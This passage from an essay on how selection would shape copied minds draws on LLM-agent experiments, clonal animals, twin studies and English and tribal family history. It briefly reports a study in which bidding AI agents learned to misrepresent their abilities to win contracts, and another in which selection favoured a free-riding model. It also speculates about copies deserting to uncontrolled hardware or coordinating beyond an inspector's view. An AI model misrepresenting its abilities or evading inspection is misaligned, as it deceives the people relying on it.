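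Selection also reduced variety quickly. In eight of the ten runs with token charges, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder. The market with fines still had about five founding lineages on average, and the lottery had about seven. A population of twenty agents is too small to show how many lineages a large economy would keep, but the comparison suggests that harsher markets would keep fewer.

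None of these agents could rob another, so the experiment tests carelessness better than predation. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) comes closer to testing exploitation. Its players contribute to a common fund and risk losing what they have kept if the fund misses its target. When the whole population played as one group, selection favored Qwen3-235B, the model that contributed least. With a 90% risk of loss, groups formed by selection reached the target in 47% of games, compared with 76% for groups formed at random.

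A player who gives less than her tablemates ends up ahead of them even if everyone, including her, gets less. In a population of one table, only being ahead of them matters. Once the population had seven or eight members, selection at moderate and high risk favored a different model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, but the result changed when selection was weak or when the researchers left out one of the competing models. Stewart and Plotkin had found a similar effect of population size on extortion.

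The way agents reproduce may also affect how violent they become. In the simulations of *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (2026), language models had to gather resources to survive, and attacks made up 9% to 14% of their actions even under moderate pressure. In another version, all the agents survived but had to attract a mate to reproduce, and the attacks stopped. Nobody had told the models how to behave. They were probably drawing on human writing about fighting and courtship, so this isn't evidence that selection had removed the attackers. But it fits the earlier argument that breeding rewards different behavior from struggle. For example, an emulation who needs a lender's approval to copy herself has a good reason not to attack the lender.

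She may also have a reason to lie to him. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Ying and colleagues (2026) in which agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents began to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts. The experiment involved no selection among lineages, but a lender who copied the winning bidders would have copied those that misrepresented themselves most successfully. To avoid this, he would have to test the bidders' abilities before paying for copies.

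## Observations of natural clones and identical twins

The language models showed no reliable loyalty to their own copies, but nothing in their history had rewarded it. Natural selection has acted on living things that copy themselves for hundreds of millions of years. Every cell in an animal's body descends from one fertilized egg, some sea anemones reproduce by splitting in two, and in a few wasp species one egg divides into more than a thousand embryos.

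### Cells that give up reproducing

*Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity* (Fisher, Cornwallis and West, 2013) compares 168 species whose cells live in groups, from bacteria to mice. In 149 of them, new cells stay with their parent, so the whole group is a clone. In the other 19, separate cells gather together, and some may be unrelated. Clonal groups had about six times as many types of cell, a measure of division of labor. They were also about twice as likely to contain sterile cells, which work for the group and leave no descendants in the next generation. Sterile cells are the closest natural equivalent to Shulman's workers who accept deletion.

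Clonal and non-clonal lineages differed most in whether their cells could still live alone. Nine of the twelve clonal lineages had produced species that can complete their life cycle only as a group. None of the five non-clonal lineages had, although relatedness in their groups can be as high as 0.98. Fisher and colleagues explain this with Hamilton's rule. In a clone, selection favors helping whenever it does any net good. When relatedness is less than perfect, a cell will sometimes do better alone, so selection preserves its ability to leave.

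The comparison rests on only 17 origins of group life. Clonal groups also had about a hundred times as many cells, and among groups with sterile cells, the clonal ones had about three times the proportion of them, but neither difference was statistically significant. Fisher, Shik and Boomsma (2020), in *The evolution of multicellular complexity*, found that all eight lineages that began living in groups in water were clonal, compared with two of six on land. Some of the apparent effect of relatedness may therefore be an effect of living in water. Fisher and colleagues regard clonality as necessary but not sufficient for complete dependence on the group.

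Even so, this is strong evidence that selection among copies can produce extreme self-sacrifice. It is weaker evidence about how emulations would behave at first, since they would start with motives that evolved in ordinary human families.

### Cheats inside the clone

Cancer begins when mutations make one line of cells multiply without the usual limits. The cancer is a variant inside a clone. It grows faster than the cells around it, and its lead compounds, as the lead of a slightly advantaged clan of emulations would. If the cancer kills the body, it usually dies too.

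Simpler groups have the same problem. As Inglis, Ryu and colleagues point out in *Does High Relatedness Promote Cheater‐Free Multicellularity in Synthetic Lifecycles?*, mutants that don't cooperate can arise even among genetically identical cells and cause cooperation to break down. The slime mold *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives as separate cells until food runs short. The cells then gather, and some die forming a stalk that holds the others up as spores. Cheats avoid becoming part of the stalk and become spores instead. When researchers kept the slime mold in conditions of low relatedness, it lost the ability to build these structures.

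Bacteria can cheat by using what others release. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, for example, releases iron-capturing molecules called siderophores, and a cell that makes none saves resources but can still use its neighbors' siderophores. According to *Multicellular group formation in Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, the bacteria produce more siderophores among relatives than among non-relatives.

Excluding strangers has a disadvantage, though. In *Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*, Driscoll and Travisano (2017) evolved yeast whose cells stayed attached after dividing, forming clonal clusters. Clusters that joined together outperformed those that stayed alone. But fast-growing single cells could also join these groups and benefit from their size without contributing to it.

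Many organisms limit cheating by starting each generation from a single cell. Suppose a tenth of the cells in a population are cheats, which leave 20% more descendants than helpers in the same body. If every new body starts from a large random mixture of cells, cheats make up about 41% of cells after ten generations. If each body instead starts from one cell, a tenth of the bodies consist entirely of cheats and the rest contain none, so the cheats have no helpers to exploit. If all-cheat bodies leave half as many offspring as the others, they make up fewer than one in 9,000 bodies after ten generations, though new mutations would add a few more.

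Early in life, animals also set aside the cells that will become eggs and sperm. *Multicellularity in animals* describes this separation, along with starting from a single cell, as a way of aligning the cells' interests. A mutant liver cell can kill a woman, but it can't be passed to her children. A few cancers escape this limit, including one in dogs and others in Tasmanian devils, because living cancer cells pass from one animal to another.

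Immune cells destroy many abnormal cells, a defense biologists call policing, and damaged cells often kill themselves through programmed cell death. Worker bees also police each other by eating eggs that other workers have laid. None of these defenses is perfect, and cancer is common in long-lived animals.

### Restarting from one saved mind

A clan that restarts its workers from one tested saved state reproduces most of these defenses. The saved state serves as the single cell, the archive keeps it apart from the working copies, and retiring copies each evening resembles programmed cell death. The clan also has an advantage over an animal, because a stored file needn't change at all.

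The comparison fails because minds also change by learning. A cell usually needs several mutations to become cancerous, but one conversation may be enough to change a person's mind about dying for her clan. If each copy has a 1% chance per subjective month of deciding to desert, a copy that lives for a day has about a 0.03% chance. A clan that runs a million such copies a day will then have about 330 deserters daily. Each has only the rest of her day to act, but if one reaches hardware that the clan doesn't control, she can go on copying herself, like the cancers that spread between dogs.

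A change of mind can also spread from one copy to another, whereas a cancerous mutation generally spreads only when the cell carrying it divides. A deserter can explain her reasons to other copies, who are likely to find them persuasive because they think as she does. The clan might then lose thousands of copies at once, even if the saved state they all started from had passed every test a week earlier.

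Frequent restarts give the clan less time to lose copies in this way, but they also discard useful learning, an objection Hanson made to Shulman's scheme. Bodies largely avoid this problem because a liver cell doesn't need to discover anything new to do its job, whereas a lawyer who restarts every morning has to read the new case law again each time.

### Twins in the laboratory

Human identical twins come from one fertilized egg and share nearly all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people. If genetic likeness makes people cooperate, identical twins should cooperate more with each other than fraternal twins do. Segal and Hershberger (1999), in *Cooperation and competition between twins*, tested this by having 59 identical and 37 fraternal pairs, aged from about 11 to 83, play a prisoner's dilemma game. They found that the type of twin was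 related to how often and how steadily pairs cooperated. *Social Development of Twins* reports that the identical twins cooperated more.

Experiments with children have given less consistent results. In *Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity*, Loh and Elliott (1998) tested 31 identical and 24 fraternal twin pairs, aged seven to nine, in Singapore. Each pair pulled an apparatus to win marbles. When the twins had to take turns winning, fraternal twins competed more, as the researchers had predicted. But when every success rewarded both children, identical twins were markedly more competitive, and fought over who got which end of the apparatus. Loh and Elliott suggest that neither identical twin was securely in charge. Two copies of a domineering executive might have the same problem.

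The largest of these experiments found no difference in generosity between identical and fraternal twins. *Prosocial and self-interested intra-twin pair behavior in monozygotic and dizygotic twins* (2018) reports on 139 identical and 302 fraternal pairs, aged six and a half, who worked at a task either for themselves or for their twin. Both groups performed about equally well when working for their twin. Identical twins performed more similarly to each other than fraternal twins did when working for themselves, but the similarity within pairs was about the same in both groups when the children worked for each other, which suggests that they were partly returning each other's efforts.

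Identical twins seem to be better than other siblings at predicting each other's choices. In *Tacit coordination in monozygotic twins, dizygotic twins and virtual twins*, children aged 7 to 13 answered questions and tried to match their partner's answers without discussing them. The 53 identical pairs agreed more often than the 85 fraternal pairs or the 42 pairs of "virtual twins", who are unrelated children of the same age growing up in one family. Copies might be even better at this, since they would also share memories. That would help them work together, but also cheat or desert together without any communication that an inspector could record.

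These experiments are weak evidence of how copies would behave when their lives or fortunes were at risk, because the children were playing for things like marbles. Twins who grew up together also differ from recent copies in ways that make it hard to predict which pair would be more loyal to each other. Twins have had years of practice at being two people, and they have never had to settle which of them keeps a home and a husband that both remember as their own.

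I think the twin results show that shared genes alone make humans at most somewhat more cooperative. The self-sacrifice of sterile cells evolved through selection on clones over many generations, which human twins have never undergone. A clan of emulations might develop such self-sacrifice much faster if Shulman is right that people could choose suitable founders and test them.

### How clones treat strangers

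The sea anemone *Anthopleura elegantissima* follows a strategy very close to the parochial one. It reproduces by splitting, and its clones cover boulders on the Pacific coast, with strips of bare rock between them. An anemone does nothing when it touches a member of its own clone, but when it touches a member of another clone, it may inflate sacs and press them against the other animal, leaving patches of stinging tissue on it.

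Francis (1976), in *Social Organization Within Clones of the Sea Anemone Anthopleura elegantissima*, counted the stinging sacs on anemones in six clones. Anemones on a border with another clone averaged about 34 each, while those in the middle, or on an edge with no neighbors, averaged about 11. In the two clones where she measured the sacs, the stinging tips were roughly four to six times as large on the border. Most border anemones also had no gonads, so they probably left sexual reproduction to the rest of the clone. All members of a clone have the same genes, so these differences must come from where each one lives, and apparently from whether it has hostile neighbors.

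Fighting between anemone colonies has limits. Ayre and Grosberg (2005), in *Behind anemone lines*, studied whole colonies instead of single pairs. When the tide comes in, some anemones move into the gap between colonies to look for space, and warriors three or four rows back reach over the others to sting the rival colony. The fighting stops after 20 or 30 minutes until the next high tide, and the border can stay in the same place for years, according to UC Davis' *Anemone Armies Battle to a Standoff*.

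The wasp *Copidosoma floridanum* lays its eggs in the eggs of moths. Each wasp egg divides into a large clone inside the growing caterpillar. Most of the clone's larvae eat the caterpillar and become adults, but some become sterile soldiers with fighting jaws and die once the others have eaten it. Researchers took caterpillars that already contained a female clone and starved some of them, which cut their weight by almost half. They then injected clusters of embryos into all the caterpillars and checked a day later whether any soldiers had attacked the injected embryos.

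| Injected embryos | Attacked in well-fed caterpillars | Attacked in starved caterpillars |
|---|---|---|
| Sisters | 18% | 12% |
| Brothers | 52% | 50% |
| Unrelated females | 76% | 80% |
| Unrelated males | 77% | 76% |

The soldiers mostly left the sisters alone, even though the sisters came from a different egg and so weren't copies. Scarcity made no clear difference. If emulations behaved similarly, members of a clan wouldn't turn on each other when hardware was scarce or become kind to strangers when it was plentiful.

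*Higher aggression towards closer relatives by soldier larvae in a polyembryonic wasp* (Dunn, Dunn and colleagues, 2014) reports a result that conflicts with this pattern. In 244 trials, soldiers placed in dishes with embryos of the opposite sex attacked closer relatives more. The researchers suggest that these large, late-hatching soldiers may specialize in fighting other species and be poor at judging relatedness within their own. The trials compared degrees of relatedness between brothers and sisters, so they don't show that soldiers attack their own clones, but they make it risky to assume that aggression falls steadily as relatedness rises.

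Female soldiers also kill most of their brothers when both sexes share a caterpillar. *Mass killing by female soldier larvae is adaptive* argues that this benefits even the males who die. A few surviving males can fertilize all the females, and they carry the same genes as their dead copies, so the clone loses little. In the paper's model, the best proportion of males to kill is about 94–98%, which agrees quite well with field data. This resembles how Shulman's clan deletes its failed experiments.

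Some flukes, a type of parasitic flatworm, also have soldiers in the clonal colonies they form inside snails. *The physical soldier caste of an invasive, human-infecting flatworm* describes soldiers of *Haplorchis pumilio* that have no reproductive organs and kill competing flukes. These soldiers are about 5% of the size of other worms in the colony but have mouthparts five times larger, a researcher told National Geographic in *This parasite uses a clone army to suck out the guts*. According to *Eusociality in parasitic flatworms* (2015), fluke soldiers attack members of their own species as well as others and are common where invasions start.

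Argentine ants fight on a much larger scale, but they aren't clones. Their supercolonies are huge networks of nests whose workers accept each other and attack workers from other supercolonies. *Behavioural and chemical evidence for multiple colonisation of the Argentine ant* found two supercolonies in South Africa's Western Cape, with a boundary at Elim. *Supercolonial structure of invasive populations of the tawny crazy ant Nylanderia fulva* notes that relatedness between nestmates has fallen in several invasive ants, including the Argentine ant, and that selfish workers might eventually break such colonies up. But members of a supercolony are usually still more closely related to each other than to outsiders. These wars show that animals can live peacefully in a group and attack outsiders without being copies of each other.

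*The Effect of Diet on Colony Recognition and Cuticular Hydrocarbon Profiles* reports more aggression between ants at a shared boundary than between ants from distant places that had never met, because earlier fights make workers more aggressive in later ones. Rival colonies have nothing to trade, so they lack the incentive that can keep traders honest over repeated dealings. In a field experiment, feeding both sides the same diet didn't significantly reduce the fighting.

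Neither anemones nor the other animals discussed here have courts. When an anemone stings its neighbor, no third clone takes its territory as punishment. The evidence that clones fight strangers therefore applies mainly to places where the law doesn't reach emulations, and it is weak evidence of how two clans would behave if both could sue. Even the anemones' truce is a poor substitute for law, because it protects only clones strong enough to hold their own borders.

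## The historical record of human families and clans

Human families have competed for centuries, both with and without courts. They reproduce slowly and pass on character poorly, but the first emulations would start with human motives. The best records come from England before 1800, where wills show how much a man owned when he died and how many of his children were still alive.

### Rich men's children

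In *Survival of the Richest*, Clark and Hamilton (2006) studied English wills from 1585 to 1638 and found that the richest men left twice as many children as the poorest. The economic historian Gregory Clark made this finding central to his book *A Farewell to Alms*. A draft chapter, *Malthus and Darwin*, uses 2,731 wills from a time when a laborer earned about £12 a year. It reports that men who left less than £25 typically had fewer than two surviving children, while those who left £1,000 or more had more than four.

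The gap between rich and poor is probably not due to poor men omitting from their wills children they had nothing to give. Fathers who omitted anyone usually omitted daughters, but the wills name 1.04 sons for every daughter, almost exactly the ratio expected if they omitted nobody. The gap also remains if one counts only whether a will names any child.

In Suffolk, men with more than £500 made up 7.9% of one generation and fathered 13.1% of the next. A group that kept growing at this rate, with every son staying in his father's wealth class, would have become the majority by the fifth generation. But nearly half of the sons of wealthier men ended up in a lower wealth class than their fathers, because the economy was barely growing and there weren't enough large farms and businesses for all of them.

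Clark infers that thrift, patience and hard work had made these sons' fathers rich, that the sons learned or inherited these traits, and that the traits spread through English society as the sons moved down it. In *Genetically Capitalist?* (2008) he emphasizes that selection in England rewarded economic success, whereas in some other societies it rewarded success in violence. He is more cautious about whether the change was genetic, and told PBS that his evidence for a change in human nature was "just suggestive".

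The economists Oded Galor and Omer Moav had already proposed a similar theory in *Natural Selection and the Origin of Economic Growth* (2002). They argue that the long struggle for survival favored traits that later made economic growth possible. Collins explains their model in *A model of the quantity-quality trade-off*. In the model, some parents prefer to have many children, while others prefer to have fewer and educate them better. When resources are scarce, educated children are better at getting them and raise more children of their own, so the preference for fewer, better-educated children spreads.

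The prosperity at the end of the model may not last. *Economic growth and evolution* reports a simulation in which adding people with a very strong preference for having many children could push a modern economy back to subsistence. Hanson's forecast of falling wages is similar, because a few people willing to copy themselves cheaply would be enough to lower everyone's pay.

*Human genealogy reveals a selective advantage to moderate fecundity* (Galor and Klemp, 2019) tests part of the theory on the family trees of nearly half a million people in Quebec between 1608 and 1800. It uses the time between a couple's wedding and first birth to estimate how easily they conceived. The most fertile couples had the most children, but moderately fertile couples had more descendants in the long run. An earlier paper, *The Biocultural Origins of Human Capital Formation* (2014), attributes this to high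 fertility harming each child's survival and education. For example, a couple with ten children who each raise three has 30 grandchildren, while a couple with eight who each raise four has 32.

This supports Hanson's claim that people who copy themselves indiscriminately would lose out to better investors. Copies wouldn't need a mother's care, but they would compete for the clan's money to pay for training and hardware. Neither the Quebec study nor the wills measure honesty, though, so a merchant who grew rich by cheating people would appear in Clark's data only as a rich man with many children.

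### What the critics dispute

Clark's critics doubt that character lasts long enough in a family to spread. Bowles (2007), in *Commentary on Clark, Gregory, A Farewell to Alms*, cites a survey that found an average correlation of 0.13 between the personalities of parents and children. If sons learn a trait only from their fathers, the correlation between grandfather and grandson is 0.13 × 0.13, or about 0.017. Genetic inheritance would preserve the likeness slightly longer, but the correlation between great-grandfather and great-grandson would still be about 0.03. Bowles concludes that family resemblance almost disappears within a century.

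But a population's average can keep shifting even if no family stays distinctive. Suppose thrift correlates with wealth at 0.2, and men who are one standard deviation richer leave 25% more children. The average father, counted once per child, is then 0.05 standard deviations thriftier than the average man. If children inherit 13% of that difference through their genes, average thrift rises by only about an eighth of a standard deviation in twenty generations, roughly the time from 1250 to 1800. Exact copies would inherit the whole difference, so the average would rise by a full standard deviation in twenty rounds of copying.

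Copying therefore mostly answers this objection, as long as the copies are nearly exact. In the first section's example, a rare variant took 142 rounds to reach half the population. If the correlation between one round and the next is 0.99, the correlation over 142 rounds is only 0.24. If it is 0.999 between rounds, it is still 0.87 over 142. A clan whose copies drifted even slightly each round could lose the trait that had made it successful.

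Critics also object that wealth is a poor measure of character. According to Bowles, personality measures explain no more than about 4% of the differences in people's earnings today. Impulsiveness, the measure closest to Clark's values, had no significant effect in the research he cites. *'You know, Ernest, the rich are different from you and me'* (McCloskey 2008) takes its title from a remark Scott Fitzgerald is said to have made to Hemingway, who replied that the rich have more money. McCloskey thinks most economic historians agree with Hemingway.

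Wealth ran in families. Clark, in *Intergenerational Transmission of Wealth*, compared 114 pairs of fathers and sons and found that a father who was 10% richer had a son who was about 5% richer. He suspects the true link was up to twice as strong, because gaps in the records weaken the measured one. But rich men left their property to their sons, so wealth could persist for generations even if the sons were lazy.

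Wealth might be a better guide to ability among emulations than among humans. One carpenter may prosper because he inherited money. A clan with a thousand carpenters, all copies of one person and working for different customers, will have roughly average luck, so its earnings will be better evidence of that person's ability, although high earnings could also come from overcharging.

Which class had the advantage is also uncertain. *Childlessness, Celibacy and Net Fertility in Pre-Industrial England* (de la Croix, Schneider and Weisdorf, 2017) accounts for people who never married or had children, and finds that the middle class did best. Location mattered too. In Clark's data, men in London left an average of 1.96 surviving children, too few to replace themselves. In *Urbanization, Health and Income in Malthusian Europe*, he asks whether large towns could have produced survival of the poorest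 instead.

Bowles adds that England wasn't unusual, because the rich also had more surviving children in parts of Sweden, Germany and France, and among the Kipsigis, who herd cattle in Kenya. Survival of the richest therefore can't easily explain why industry took off in England and not elsewhere. This is a serious problem for Clark's theory of the Industrial Revolution, but the wider pattern strengthens his evidence that owning property helped people leave descendants. Inheritance by copying doesn't affect either conclusion.

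The last objection is that the link between wealth and children disappeared. Clark and Cummins, in *Malthus to Modernity*, examine 14,865 wills of men who died between 1500 and 1914. Among men who married before 1780, the richest tenth averaged 4.2 surviving children and the poorest tenth 2.4. Among those who married later, every wealth group averaged about 3.2. About a century later, the rich began having fewer children than the poor.

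Rich men fathered fewer children, although they could still afford as many as before. The change was mostly complete within about forty years, much too quickly for selection to have caused it. Exact copying wouldn't prevent a similar change, because wealthy clans could all adopt a fashion for spending money on something other than copies. But exact copying would make the fashion easier to undo, since any clan indifferent to it could grow quickly and pass that indifference on to its copies unchanged.

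### Where killing paid

In medieval England, a killer's property went to the king, so the king's officials had a financial reason to investigate every suspicious death. According to *Malthus and Darwin*, homicide killed about 0.2 to 0.25 men per thousand each year around 1200. The rate was 3.6 among the Yanomamö of the Amazon in the early 1970s, and 15 among the Ache of Paraguay when they lived in the forest.

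Violence was a poor way to leave descendants in England, even for those who specialized in it. Between 1330 and 1479, it caused 26% of deaths in royal and ducal families. A man aged 20 in these families could expect to live another 22 years, compared with about 30 for a manorial tenant. Over the next two centuries, the families barely replaced themselves. They had more surviving children than the average person only after 1730, when violence caused about 3% of their deaths. They stayed rich, however, and much of the land that supported them had come from earlier wars.

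The anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon (1988), in *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Warfare in a Tribal Population*, reported the opposite result for the Yanomamö. Men who had killed someone had more children than other men of the same age:

| Age | Average children, killers | Average children, other men | Number of killers | Number of other men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20–24 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 5 | 78 |
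| 25–30 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 14 | 58 |
| 31–40 | 2.83 | 2.02 | 43 | 61 |
| Over 40 | 6.99 | 4.19 | 75 | 46 |

Killers had about three times as many children as non-killers overall, but largely because they were older. Among men over 40, killers had about two thirds more children than non-killers.

The table includes only men who were alive when Chagnon counted them. A man who joined a raid at 22 and died in it doesn't appear. If such men left one child each, and no men who never killed had died, the advantage of the oldest killers would disappear if 47% of those who took up killing had died before the survey. The proportion needed would actually be higher, because men who never killed also died young. Killers may also have had some other quality, such as strength or many brothers, that would have brought them wives anyway.

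Stephen Beckerman and colleagues (2009) looked for the same pattern among the Waorani of Ecuador, who may have had the highest homicide rate anthropologists have recorded. For *Life Histories, Blood Revenge, and Reproductive Success Among the Waorani of Ecuador*, they interviewed 121 elders about their families and about raids, and compiled the raiding histories of 95 warriors. The more aggressive warriors had fewer children who survived to adulthood than the milder ones did.

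The researchers suggest that the timing of revenge explains the difference. Yanomamö feuds had quiet periods when a successful killer could marry and raise children. Among the Waorani, revenge continued with little pause, and the victims' relatives could kill a killer's wife and children as well as the man himself.

In many societies with blood revenge, according to *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, the victim's family may take revenge even if the death was an accident. Relatives who knew nothing about the killing become part of the feud. Emulations could face a similar problem if clans had to answer for their members without courts. A feud has no obvious end, and a clan with archived copies could continue one for as long as it had hardware. Hanson's proposal to punish a whole clan for one member's fraud also holds relatives responsible, but a court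 can set a fine and end the matter.

### The Mongol lineage

The best-known claim that conquest left many descendants is about Genghis Khan. In *The Genetic Legacy of the Mongols* (2003), Tatiana Zerjal and colleagues reported a group of closely related Y chromosomes, which fathers pass to sons, in about 8% of the men they sampled between the Pacific and the Caspian Sea. That would mean about 0.5% of the world's men carry one. They estimated that the lineage began in Mongolia about a thousand years ago and proposed that Genghis Khan's powerful male relatives had spread it by having many children.

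Later researchers have questioned the lineage's connection to Genghis Khan's family. It is most common in the Kerey tribe of Kazakhstan, where 76.5% of men carry it, but *Inferring human history in East Asia from Y chromosomes* considers it unlikely that they inherited it from him. *Y-Chromosomal insights into the paternal genealogy of the Kerey tribe* treats it as one of the founding lineages of a wider Mongol clan, the Niru'un. Nobody has found Genghis Khan's grave, so geneticists can't test his DNA. *Molecular Genealogy of a Mongol Queen's Family* proposes a different lineage for him, based on graves in eastern Mongolia that it attributes to the imperial family.

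The estimated reproductive advantage from conquest depends heavily on how many men already carried the lineage in 1200. About 20 million men, half a percent of the world's total, carry it today. World population has grown roughly twentyfold since 1200, so an average man of that time would have about 20 male-line descendants today. If the whole lineage came from one man in 1200, it outgrew the average by a factor of a million, which requires about 60% more sons per generation for 800 years. If a thousand Mongols already carried it, about 27% more would have been enough.

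Even a 27% advantage is huge by the standards of the first section. But inheriting the khan's Y chromosome didn't mean inheriting his personality, and his great-great-grandsons got only about a sixteenth of their genes from him. Their rank and armies probably helped them more than any inherited fierceness. A conqueror who could copy himself would pass on his whole character, including whatever had made him want to conquer.

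Unlike Waorani warriors, the Mongol rulers could also defeat the people who wanted revenge, and then protect their children and property for generations. English nobles had wealth and armed followers but kept fighting rivals who had them too. Among the Yanomamö, a killer seems to have needed only enough peace between raids to raise a family. In each case, how much a man gained from violence depended mainly on whether he could keep what he had won, so an emulated predator's prospects would depend less on how fierce he was than on who could still retaliate after the theft.

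### Relatives and strangers

Societies with close-knit families tend to trust outsiders less. In *The Church, Intensive Kinship, and Global Psychological Variation* (2019), Jonathan Schulz and colleagues ranked societies by how tightly kinship traditionally bound their members, using customs such as cousin marriage and living with extended family. People from societies with tighter kinship were less trusting of strangers and less likely to donate blood. Their diplomats at the United Nations, who had immunity and didn't have to pay parking fines, left more of them unpaid.

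Schulz and his coauthors trace part of this difference to the medieval Western Church, which banned marriage between cousins and so weakened clans. People in countries that had spent longer under that Church had looser family ties and trusted strangers more. The same pattern appeared between regions of Europe and among the children of immigrants, which makes it less likely that national wealth or law explains the whole pattern.

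In *Kinship, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Moral Systems*, Benjamin Enke (2019) found that societies with tight kinship rely more on shame, revenge and loyalty to the group to enforce morality, while those with loose kinship rely more on guilt and on rules that apply to everybody. This difference resembles the one between the parochial and generous clans in the game-theory models.

These studies can't fully separate cause from effect, because people who live under bad courts have good reason both to rely on relatives and to distrust strangers. And someone who distrusts strangers too much to lend to them may never have cheated anyone. The first emulations would also keep the habits they grew up with, so copies of a woman raised to trust strangers would probably keep trusting them for a while, however many copies she had. The studies are better evidence of how centuries of clan life might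 change emulations.

Clans can still support a large economy. In *The Clan and the Corporation* (2017), Avner Greif and Guido Tabellini compare China, where people cooperated mainly through clans, with Europe, where they formed corporations such as guilds, universities and self-governing towns. A clan's rules were easy to enforce because its members felt a duty to their relatives. Corporations brought together people who weren't related, so they had to develop laws and courts that worked between strangers. Each arrangement reinforced the morality that supported it, and both lasted for centuries.

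### Why firms might guard against clans

Hanson argues that industrial economies deliberately gave up much of the cooperation that clans provide. Farming families gained from living and working together for generations. Industry needed people to move to new cities, change jobs and deal fairly with unrelated colleagues, while clans encouraged them to stay put and hire their cousins. He therefore expects firms and cities of emulated minds to watch for nepotism among copies and avoid relying too heavily on any one clan.

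This caution makes sense only if hiring copies prevents more loss from dishonesty than it sacrifices in skill. Suppose a manager loses 1% of output to dishonesty when she hires her own copies and 5% when she hires outsiders. An outsider who is 10% more productive is still the better choice, since 1.10 × 0.95 is 1.045, compared with 0.99 for a copy. A copy is the better choice only if the outsider is less than about 4% more productive.

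Human clans had few members to choose from, and those members disliked leaving home. A copy clan would have neither problem. It could staff a thousand new offices overnight and close them a week later, so it would give up much less flexibility than a human clan did. But it would still have to fill every job with versions of one person, so Hanson's argument is stronger for a firm that needs lawyers, welders and nurses than for one that needs ten thousand lawyers.

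Hanson also assumes that someone in the firm wants to stop nepotism. Shareholders usually would, because it reduces their profits. If one clan owned the shares and held the senior jobs, it might accept less productive workers in exchange for loyalty, and it would lose business only if competing firms did better.

### Traders who shared a reputation

Some commercial groups have prospered by trading mainly with their own members. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), Greif describes the Maghribis, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century and whose letters survived in a Cairo synagogue. A merchant who shipped goods abroad needed an agent there to sell them, and the agent could easily lie about the price. Greif argues that the Maghribis hired agents from within the group, shared news about their conduct and refused to hire anyone who had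 cheated a member. An agent who stole from one merchant therefore risked losing every member's business.

The historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie (2012) dispute this in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*. They find that the merchants also used courts and did business with outsiders, and they see little evidence of group-wide boycotts. Greif has defended his interpretation. If Edwards and Ogilvie are right, the Maghribis prospered partly because of the kind of law Hanson's forecast assumes.

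Even on Greif's account, the arrangement protected merchants only from other members, and would not have punished a Maghribi for cheating a Genoese. It also limited growth. Greif contrasts the Maghribis with traders from Genoa, who hired agents outside their own circle and developed formal legal institutions to control them. The Genoese system was more expensive to run, but it let merchants hire any competent agent, and Italian traders eventually dominated the Mediterranean. This supports Hanson, though Italian naval power was also a major reason for that dominance.

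Greif has studied another medieval practice that protected outsiders better and closely resembles Hanson's idea of lending to a whole copy family. If a merchant from Florence defaulted on a debt in London and Florence's courts wouldn't make him pay, a London court could seize the goods of any other Florentine in town. This gave Florence a reason to discipline its merchants. The system declined in the late thirteenth century, which Greif attributes partly to its own success. As trade grew, merchants could more easily lie about where they came from, and rich merchants grew tired of paying for strangers' defaults. An emulation would find it harder to hide her clan, but her richer copies might still object to paying her debts.

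## The historical record of powerful groups and weak owners

Some owners in a world of emulations could do much less to protect themselves than a Florentine merchant in London, who could trade, go to court or leave town. Biological humans would think far too slowly to compete for jobs, though they might own a large share of the economy. Hanson expects emulations to fall behind too, because their minds would become inflexible after a few subjective centuries and they would have to retire and live on their savings. A whole clan could lose its livelihood if nobody needed its trade any more. These owners could neither earn much nor win a fight, so their safety would depend on whether stronger groups left their property alone.

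### Law instead of shared values

Hanson has argued since 2009 that the weak should worry less about whether the strong share their values and more about whether everyone lives under the same law. He points out that someone choosing a country to retire to wants low prices, pleasant company and little crime, and doesn't need a survey of the inhabitants' values. If the law that very capable minds use to protect their property from each other also covers weaker owners, he expects the weaker owners to live comfortably.

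In *Human Legacies When Robots Rule The Earth*, Hanson (2016) applies this to emulations. He thinks they could easily buy the rest of the Earth but would want little from it beyond energy, raw materials and cooling for their cities. Biological humans would live on their investments, much as retirees do now. Hanson argues that workers today don't kill retirees and take their savings because doing so would threaten the legal, financial and political order that workers also rely on, and because many workers know retirees personally.

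Hanson admits an obvious weakness in the comparison. Workers today expect to grow old, but emulations don't expect to become biological humans. He answers that retired emulations would be vulnerable in ways similar to biological humans. A working emulation who wants a safe retirement would have a reason to protect idle owners in general, and retired emulations would be political allies of biological humans.

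Retired emulations might be weak allies for biological humans. A pensioner's vote now counts as much as a worker's, but Hanson expects emulations to weight votes by speed. If a typical worker runs a thousand times as fast as a human, a retiree running at human speed would have a thousandth of the worker's voting power. Retired emulations might do better to rely on their own clans, whose working members share their past and expect to retire too. Few biological humans would have relatives in these clans. If a thousand clans earned most of the wages, and each cared about a hundred people its original had known, they would protect 100,000 people out of eight billion.

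### Why a majority might not rob a minority

Katja Grace, a researcher who at first doubted Hanson's claim, worked out why law might hold even among minds with no human sympathies. She treats law as a large group's commitment to side with whoever is under attack. Plotters must win over most of that group to rob a minority, and anyone they approach can report them. Those who join also end up in a smaller group that has just shown it will rob minorities, and they may be in the next minority it robs. The plot fails if too many members fear this, even if some feel safe.

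This fear is central to Assadi's proposal in *The case for AI property rights* (2026) that AI systems with lasting goals should earn wages and own property, so that they would have something to lose if property became insecure. Assadi asks why the other 49 states don't seize Alaska's wealth, which he puts at about $1 trillion. They could amend the constitution to make this legal, and they would easily win a war. Affection for Alaskans is part of the explanation, but he thinks the main reason is that every other owner would wonder who was next, and people would stop working and investing. Hanson's 1994 example of blond people who see the tall people killed relies on the same fear.

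Some simple arithmetic shows when the fear is strong enough. Suppose the victims own a share v of all wealth, and the others divide it in proportion to what they already have. Each robber's holdings grow by a factor of 1/(1 − v). Suppose also that the precedent adds a chance p that she will later lose everything herself. Leaving aside lost production and any later robberies, she gains on average only if

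(1 − p)/(1 − v) > 1

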